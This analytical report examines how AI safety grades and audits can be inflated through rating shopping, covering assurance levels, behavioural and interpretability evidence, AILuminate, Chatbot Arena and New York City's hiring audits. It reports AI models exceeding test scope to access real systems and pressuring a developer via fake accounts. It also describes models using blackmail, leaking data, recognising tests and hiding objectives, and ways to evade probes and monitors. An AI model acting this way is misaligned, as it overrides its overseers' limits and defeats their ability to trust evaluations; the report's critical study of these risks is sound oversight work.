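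The case shows that a plant with a very high grade can be dangerous, but not how often this happens. Primus conducted about 15,000 audits a year and passed between 97.5% and 98.7% of them from 2008 to 2010. Lenient auditing could explain those pass rates, but so could good preparation by growers and a pass mark of only 80%. Finding out how often highly graded plants are dangerous would require unannounced visits to a random sample of plants rated "superior" to test them for bacteria. When the FDA visited Jensen Farms unannounced in September 2011, it found listeria in 13 of 39 samples.

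The case also does not show that the farm got a better score by paying for the audit. An auditor hired by the retailers would also have given 96% if it had used the same scoring rules. Payment may have influenced the rules themselves, since growers would probably prefer an auditor that ignored voluntary guidance. Primus's president told investigators that the company would be "a rogue element" if it held growers to higher standards than the industry's own. The House Energy and Commerce Committee did not establish whether fear of losing clients explained this view.

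AI certifiers will face the same choice about what to score, because much AI safety guidance is voluntary. If they deduct points only for breaking the law, a developer could skip an important safeguard and still receive the top grade, even though the auditor recorded the omission.

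## What behavioural and interpretability evidence can support

Shopping for a favorable rating can inflate grades more when scores contain more error, so how much it could inflate AI grades depends on how accurate AI safety assessments are. Most of these assessments use behavioral evidence, which comes from a model's outputs during tests. Researchers are also developing interpretability evidence, which comes from a model's internal computations.

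### How large the error might be

Some of the error is due to chance and is easy to calculate. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as an exercise. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. At the observed rate, an evaluator who did only five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no violation.

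Researchers often leave out uncertainty ranges. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models scored too close together for the test to separate them well. On such a test, luck or the wording of the prompts could decide which model gets the higher grade.

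Running more tests reduces random error, but evaluators can still overlook evidence in the results. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that the company found a fourth incident in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Even with full access to its own records, the developer initially missed one of the four known incidents, and outside evaluators usually have much less access.

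Developers who shop for a favourable rating can exploit only errors that differ between evaluators. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, every evaluator could overrate its safety, much as the credit rating agencies all made the same mistake about house prices. Publishing every score would not reveal this shared error.

The size of both errors is largely unknown for AI safety grades. Estimating the first would require several evaluators to grade the same version of a model without seeing each other's results. The second is harder to estimate because someone has to know the correct grade.

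### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe which errors an audit can rule out. Each level includes the access granted at the level below and adds more.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
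| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sloppy practices; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties |
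| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

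The levels also differ in what an auditor can conclude. After three weeks of querying a system, a level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That result is limited to what the auditor's search found, and a better-equipped team might still find such evidence. A level 2 auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests, so it can catch a developer that reported only its best results. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using.

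The rules on independence get stricter at higher levels. A level 1 auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and requires auditors to spread their income across clients. Only level 3 requires that someone other than the developer pay for the audit. It also requires extensive interpretability research on the developer's models.

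In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Until then, the levels that auditors can reach all allow the developer to pay for the audit. Auditors also depend most on what the developer tells them at these levels, so a lenient auditor can easily give its client the benefit of the doubt.

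### Why a clean test record cannot rule out a hidden objective

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's outputs cannot prove that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals from its users or developer. A model that hides such a goal whenever it is tested has the same test record as a model that never had one.

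Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in 1% of the tests it fails to recognize as tests. The evaluator then runs 1,000 tests and sees nothing wrong. If the model never recognizes a test, the chance of a hidden objective falls to about one in 440,000. If it recognizes 99% of them, only about ten tests provide any information, and the chance falls to 4.5%. If it recognizes all of them, the chance stays at 5% no matter how many tests the evaluator runs.

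Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral evidence for many claims, including that a model has a dangerous ability. Tests can also measure bias, or how well a model withstands a specified kind of attack. Claims that something is absent, such as deception, are harder to support with this evidence. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if nobody independent can reproduce the check or if the claim goes beyond what the evidence can support.

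Aviation and medicine also rely heavily on testing, and regulators approve planes and drugs without ruling out every failure. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers and doctors know more about how planes and drugs fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions these products will face. They say frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

Another approach, which researchers call AI control, is to assume that the model may have a hidden objective and assess whether the developer's safeguards would contain it. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, giving models better ways to escalate a conflict substantially reduced how often they used blackmail. An evaluator could grade safeguards like these without determining the model's objectives. But the grade would be valid only while the safeguards remained effective, and it would be little guide to how a copy of the model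 would behave elsewhere without them.

### Models that recognize tests

The 99% in the example above is invented, and evaluators do not know the real figure for any current model. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that the company's models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

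Improvement is also hard to interpret when models can recognise that they are being tested. In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organizations disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being tested.

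Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20% of test runs and its successor in only 4%. Training may have removed four-fifths of the misbehaviour, or the new model may be just as bad but recognize 80% of the tests and behave perfectly in those. A grade based on the test results would rise by the same amount in either case.

Believing it is in a test might also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that thinks nobody can be hurt may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for test recognition by lowering every score, because they do not always know whether it made the model behave better or worse.

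### Evidence from inside a model

Examining a model's internal computations might help detect a hidden objective, since the model still has to compute with that objective. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. A circuit is a group of the model's components that researchers think performs a particular task.

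Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a component matters. They might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and then on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then repeat the second run with one component's activations replaced by those from the first. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably carries information about the location. Researchers can assemble a candidate circuit by repeating this for many components.

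Some of the best evidence for these methods comes from blind auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In a game that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that was denied access to data. The right answer is known, as it is with secretly planted flaws, so researchers can use these games to measure how often auditors miss a real problem.

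It is less clear how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the weaker team also lacked data. The teams also know that someone may have planted an objective. An objective that arose by accident during training might be harder to find, and auditors would not know whether to keep looking.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Another study found that in some reasoning models, the internal signal to refuse a harmful request dropped sharply just before the answer began, so someone who read only the answer would not have known the signal had been there.

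Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe with that false-alarm rate that catches 97% of the deceptive responses will flag 97 of them and 999 honest ones. Only about one in eleven flagged responses would be deceptive, so an evaluator would need another way to check them. The probe could still save a lot of work by reducing the number of responses to read from 100,000 to about 1,100.

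Interpretability checks require access to a model's weights and activations, which independent evaluators usually don't have. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, think it is unclear whether current methods work well enough on the failures that behavioral tests handle badly.

### How claims about a model's insides go wrong

Interpretability researchers can disagree even about small networks. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performs group operations, a generalized form of arithmetic. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right, but that the methods behind them produced results that could not be compared directly. A certifier that relied on either of the first two papers would have had peer-reviewed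 support for a partly wrong conclusion.

The choice of measurement can also create a false result. Lan and colleagues imagine a model that reads descriptions of patients and decides whether each case is urgent. Researchers use patching to identify the components behind this decision. The data are sound, and auditors reproduce the main results. But the researchers measured only the probability that the model would say "urgent", and several of the components they identified have no real influence on the choice between "urgent" and "non-urgent".

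For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" a 20% probability, "non-urgent" 40%, and all other words 40%. After patching, the figures are 30%, 60% and 10%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, so the component looks important, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent".

Researchers may also describe a sound result too strongly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They used a ladder with three rungs:

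- Association: a probe can show that certain activations predict refusal, but the model may not use that information.
- Intervention: patching can show that changing a component changes the model's answers to the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: stronger evidence is needed to show that a particular answer would have been different without the component, or that no other part of the model could have done the same job.

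Finding a circuit that produces deceptive answers does not establish that it is the only one. A developer might disable it and report having removed "the" deception circuit, but the model could still deceive people if it has a second pathway.

Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of the claims they could score used language that implied stronger evidence than the method provided. The share fell to 47% when they excused wording that might only be a convention. They warn that this doesn't show the findings themselves are untrustworthy. The scoring treated a claim that a model "may encode" something the same as a claim that it does, and language models did most of the classification.

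Seven of those language models graded every claim, and all seven agreed on the strength of the wording only 34% of the time. When the researchers ran their main grader again through an automated process, it found overstatement in 41.9% of claims instead of 53.5%. A certifier that used an AI model to grade safety evidence might get a different grade if it ran the model again, which would give developers another way to shop for a better rating.

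Some researchers think interpretability should be judged by whether it works on useful tasks, even if the explanation behind it is incomplete. By that standard, a certifier could use a deception probe without knowing exactly what it detects. Joshi and colleagues reply that probes and similar tools often fail on data unlike their test data. A certifier would want to know when that will happen, since a new model or a new kind of user could cause it.

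### Grading the evidence itself

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared standards for checking these claims. One of their early examples is a ten-item checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit, meaning one with no unnecessary parts. Its items include whether the researchers tested the circuit on new data and whether they intervened on it. A language model reads the explanation and marks each item as present or missing.

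Their toy example passes eight of the ten items. It does not show that the same circuit appears from different random starting values, or that an equally good choice during the search would have led to the same circuit. Despite the high score, these two failures mean that the circuit could be one of several equally plausible ones. The imaginary medical study also passed most of the audit, but one bad measurement still overturned its main conclusion.

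Lan and colleagues also sketch letter grades from A to E. Software would estimate how close a circuit is to minimal, from 0 to 1, with grade cutoffs from 0.95 down to 0.60. They intend the results as suggestions for people to check, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. If developers needed an A, they could try several ways of measuring the circuit and report the one that cleared the cutoff. They could also do better on the checklist by writing a more complete explanation, because the tool examines the text and does not repeat the experiment.

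Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would require an independent verifier to repeat a developer's experiments. To support a claim such as "this model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", the developer would provide a probe, a patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The verifier would rerun all three in a secure computing environment. An independent body could set the minimum passing scores in advance, and the developer and verifier could agree to raise them but not lower them. The verifier would publish its verdict even if it could not reproduce the developer's results.

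These last two rules would make it harder for a verifier to loosen its standard for a client, or for a developer to hide a bad result. The technical tests are less ready. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but that secure environments cannot yet handle the full set of tests on models above 405 billion. A developer might also train its model to produce the internal patterns the tests look for. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder, but nobody knows by how much.

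### What the word "low" leaves out

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how much a short grade can leave out. It rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is. The report is 186 pages long and supports this rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

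Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They tended to agree that the risk had been low as of July, but they found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and were not sure that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

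They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. A low-risk rating based on limited capability may not apply to the next model. A customer would have more reason to expect the rating to last if it were based on good safeguards.

The review also provides limited assurance. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. It would probably fall short of level 1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, where auditors run their own tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

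If a certifier had to reduce all this to one letter, it might average a B for the level of risk and a D for the evidence into a C. That would make both the risk look worse and the evidence look better than METR judged them to be. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting different kinds of safety evidence separately for a related reason. A certifier could publish both letters, along with the main reason for the verdict and the date or event that would make the verdict obsolete.

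The same report also rated the risk from models that automate AI research as "low". According to the ai.rud.is post, this rating had not changed since the previous report, but Anthropic was less confident in it because its best tests had become too easy for the models. METR had much more access when it reviewed this section, including to a private version of the report and extensive other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of greater danger, which a customer who saw only the "low" rating would not have known.

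## AI grades, leaderboards and audits observed so far

The evidence on AI grades so far comes from a chatbot benchmark that AI companies help run, two assessments that developers did not commission, a leaderboard where companies could hide their worse results, and a New York City law that requires employers to have their hiring software audited.

### How AILuminate sets its grades

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, tests a chatbot with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate* how version 1.0 turns the answers into a grade. A group of specialized AI models labels each answer safe or unsafe, and people check a small sample. The chatbot's score is its percentage of unsafe answers. Every grade except the highest depends on how that score compares with a reference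 system's.

| Grade | Requirement | Unsafe answers allowed if the reference gives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe answers, whatever the reference scores | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference's rate | 3% to just under 6% |
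| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | 6% or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two safest-scoring models among fairly small, openly available ones and using the worse of their two scores. At least two such models therefore always earn a grade of Good or better, even if both are quite unsafe.

This relative scale gets stricter as the reference models improve. If their rate falls from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stays at 1.6% drops from Good to Fair. MLCommons can thus keep the upper grades from filling up without redesigning the scale, a process that took the EU years for its energy labels. However, a Good from one year may not mean the same as a Good from another. To tell whether chatbots have become safer, a buyer would need percentages from the same set of prompts. MLCommons may also correct its online results when problems arise, so anyone tracking them needs to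 save copies.

The top grade, Excellent, is especially sensitive to errors by the AI models that judge the answers. These judges are much more likely to call a safe answer unsafe than the reverse. This bias partly cancels out in the relative grades because it affects the reference models too, but nothing offsets it in the absolute standard for Excellent. If the judges wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500, a perfectly safe chatbot would be recorded as giving 0.2% unsafe answers and miss the top grade. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

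AILuminate also uses fixed prompts and assesses only one answer at a time. In a related study, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that adapts its prompts to the model it is attacking. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good AILuminate grade is therefore better evidence of how a model responds to ordinary users than of how it responds to determined attackers.

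### What developers can do before and after the test

MLCommons is a nonprofit industry association whose board includes academics and representatives of large and small companies. Anyone could join the group that designed AILuminate, and contributors included employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The first results covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them. Companies that sponsored the project could also have their systems included.

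Sponsoring a benchmark is different from buying a grade, and the rules for converting scores into grades are the same for everyone. But a sponsor that expected a poor grade could decline to appear in the published results, which could then look better than results for all sponsors' systems would.

Developers can practice on sample prompts, while the official grade relies on hidden ones. Ghosh and colleagues considered limiting developers to very few evaluations, but version 1.0 did not adopt this limit, so a developer could keep adjusting its system and retesting until it got a lucky result. Some developers might also see the hidden prompts, because testing a model on its developer's own servers means sending the prompts there.

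MLCommons has rules against some of these tactics. A developer may not train a chatbot to refuse whole topics just because the benchmark covers them, and it may not advertise a grade for a system that differs from the one tested. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to enforce these rules, so a dishonest developer might not be caught.

### Grades that developers did not ask for

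The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, none of which commissioned the grades. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know best, and the overall score is the average across areas. The table compares the July 2026 edition with the previous one.

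| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade and only one got a higher grade, the opposite of inflation. Some margins were small. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Google DeepMind kept its C by 0.01. The new edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel, so grades could have changed even if companies' practices had not. But the reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises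 to pause if their models approached certain danger limits.

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Companies can also submit evidence through a survey, and whether they do is one of the 37 indicators. Five of the nine companies responded in 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five had also responded for the previous edition. The latest survey asks companies about their financial ties to each outside evaluator they use, which could help researchers study testing that developers pay for.

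The Future of Life Institute takes no fee for its assessments, but it has strong views. It exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it would be safe. A reader who disagrees with that position might find some of the grades too harsh.

A second outside assessment, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research organization FAR.AI, tests models directly. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

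A cost in dollars shows differences that a pass-fail grade would hide. But the cost depends on the attackers' skill, and "held" means only that FAR.AI's attacks failed. FAR.AI has also helped developers test their models before and after release, so even this independent ranking comes from an organization that works with the industry.

The AI Safety Index ranks Google DeepMind third, well above xAI, but FAR.AI found that the safeguards on both companies' models were easy to break. Both results could be correct, because a company can have better safety practices overall and still release a model with weak safeguards.

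The top grade in the AI Safety Index is C+, while at least two models are sure to get a Good from AILuminate. This difference does not show that developers get more lenient grades when they take part, because the Index grades companies' practices and AILuminate grades chatbots' answers. To test that, researchers would need evaluators that charge developers and evaluators that don't to grade the same model for the same risk. Bond ratings allowed a similar comparison in the early 1970s, when Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged issuers.

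### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-measured case of something like rating shopping in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by popularity rather than safety. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site scores each model on its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that the platform let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew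 private testing was possible.

To measure the benefit of publishing only the best of several scores, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. If the published margins of error are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. A developer that published only the better score would have gained several places without improving its model.

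They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in what voters liked, so choosing the higher-scoring version could have given users a better product as well as a score raised by luck.

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model whose true scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, and chance typically moves each measured score by another 10. The best measured score would be about 28 points above the average. On average, half of that advantage would be luck, so a leaderboard that published only the best score would overstate that version's quality by about 14 points.

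The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its own simulation. A summary of the findings gives about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures show that private testing raises the published score, but Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not say how much Meta gained.

Private testing also gives a developer more of the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, compared with 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. To measure the data's effect, they trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts resembling those on the leaderboard. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%,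 but improved its performance on other tasks only a little. This is direct evidence that training on test-like material can raise a score much more than general ability.

Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was getting few votes. Their real-world test used only two pairs of models. They acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses, since a developer may need to choose between unfinished versions and voters should not know whose model they are judging.

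In December 2024, Chatbot Arena published a testing policy that promised to show models to voters at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues still found large differences afterward in how often models were shown. They recommend publishing every score permanently, including scores for private versions, and setting a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. If the limit applied only to versions tested at once, a developer could still test three more each month, so the rule about publishing every score matters more. Chatbot Arena also did not guarantee that customers could use the same version that appeared on its leaderboard, a gap that AILuminate's rules are meant to close.

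### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest public record of AI audits in which the audited side chooses and pays the auditor. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and applicants receive notice. The employer or the software vendor hires the auditor.

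The audits compare how the software treats people of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a tool cannot fail the audit, but an employer that publishes a low ratio may be sued.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching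 and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the missing reports do not prove that employers broke it. The law applies if an employer relies on the software alone, gives the software's output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two companies could use the same tool and have different obligations because one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews.

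An employer can also commission an audit and keep the result private if it is unfavorable. The city has no central register, so outsiders cannot distinguish this employer from one that does not use such software. Staying silent may even be cheaper, because the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

Selective publication could make hiring software look fairer than it is. If 100 employers each commission an audit, 40 of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8, and half of those 40 employers withhold their results, then 25% of the published audits will contain a low ratio, compared with 40% of all the audits. Nobody knows how often employers withhold results, because nobody has a list of all the audits employers have commissioned.

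Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8, but that 53% of the audits in their own larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be. A company can therefore advertise that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8 even when the same report contains a low ratio that would concern an applicant.

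### How much the published audits leave out

Missing data makes many of these ratios unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 45% of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the true rate for women would be 30% and the ratio 0.6. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.27.

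Gerchick and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8 in the worst case. The share was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. These figures are limits on what might be true, so they do not show that the tools discriminated.

Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing their data. An employer can rely on an audit that pools other employers' results and includes little or none of the employer's own data. If there is not enough real data, an auditor can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, so such an audit could make a biased tool look fair.

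*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the law lets auditors decide how they access the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. This would make it easy for an auditor to please a client without breaking a rule. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients that failed may not have published their results.

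It is also hard to track whether results improved. Some employers or auditors replaced each old report with the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a 2024 counterpart, and some of those counterparts appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department.

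The gap between one problem and 17 shows that the city's reviewers missed a lot, but not that the auditors inflated their results, because a report can break the rules by omitting a date even if all its ratios are correct. The department agreed to make most of the Comptroller's recommended changes. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will enforce its rules more aggressively in general.

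### Whether AI safety grades have become inflated

Nobody has yet shown that AI safety grades have risen without a matching improvement in safety. The closest evidence comes from the Chatbot Arena experiments, which measured how much a developer can gain by hiding scores, but those scores reflect what voters like rather than safety. New York's audits measure fairness, and researchers cannot see the unpublished results that would reveal a bias. The AI Safety Index has graded companies on safety in several editions, but in the latest one more companies' grades fell than rose.

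The conditions for inflation are nevertheless in place. Developers or their customers can often choose which results to publish, test scores contain a lot of chance error, and training on test-like material raises scores. The lack of proof that grades have inflated is only weak reassurance, since most AI grading schemes are too new to show a trend and few keep a public record of every test.

MLCommons could look for early signs by comparing chatbots' scores on its practice prompts with their scores on new hidden prompts of similar difficulty. If a chatbot's unsafe answers fell from 2% to 0.5% on the practice prompts but stayed at 2% on the new ones, its developer had probably trained for the test. A similar gap between the existing hidden prompts and the new ones would be more worrying, because the official grades depend on the existing hidden prompts.

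## Contracts, laws and proposals on who chooses and pays AI evaluators

A developer can shop for a favorable safety grade if it can choose its evaluators, keep bad reports from the public, and drop an evaluator secretly. During 2026, developers, evaluators and lawmakers argued over all of these points and over who should pay the evaluators.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence".

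Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies privately asked for much more control. The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The second rule would protect secrets but also make each evaluator more dependent on one developer.

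Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety findings. How a developer trained a model may be valuable to competitors and may also explain why the model deceives people. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts.

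Both companies still wanted strict control as of October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The report is therefore better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what their final contracts allow.

Anthropic's exception for new firms could still matter a great deal, because qualified evaluators are scarce and any increase in supply would have to come mostly from new firms. With no reputation to protect and few other clients, these firms are the least able to resist a developer that can block their reports. OpenAI's stated practice protects readers more, because they at least learn that something is missing.

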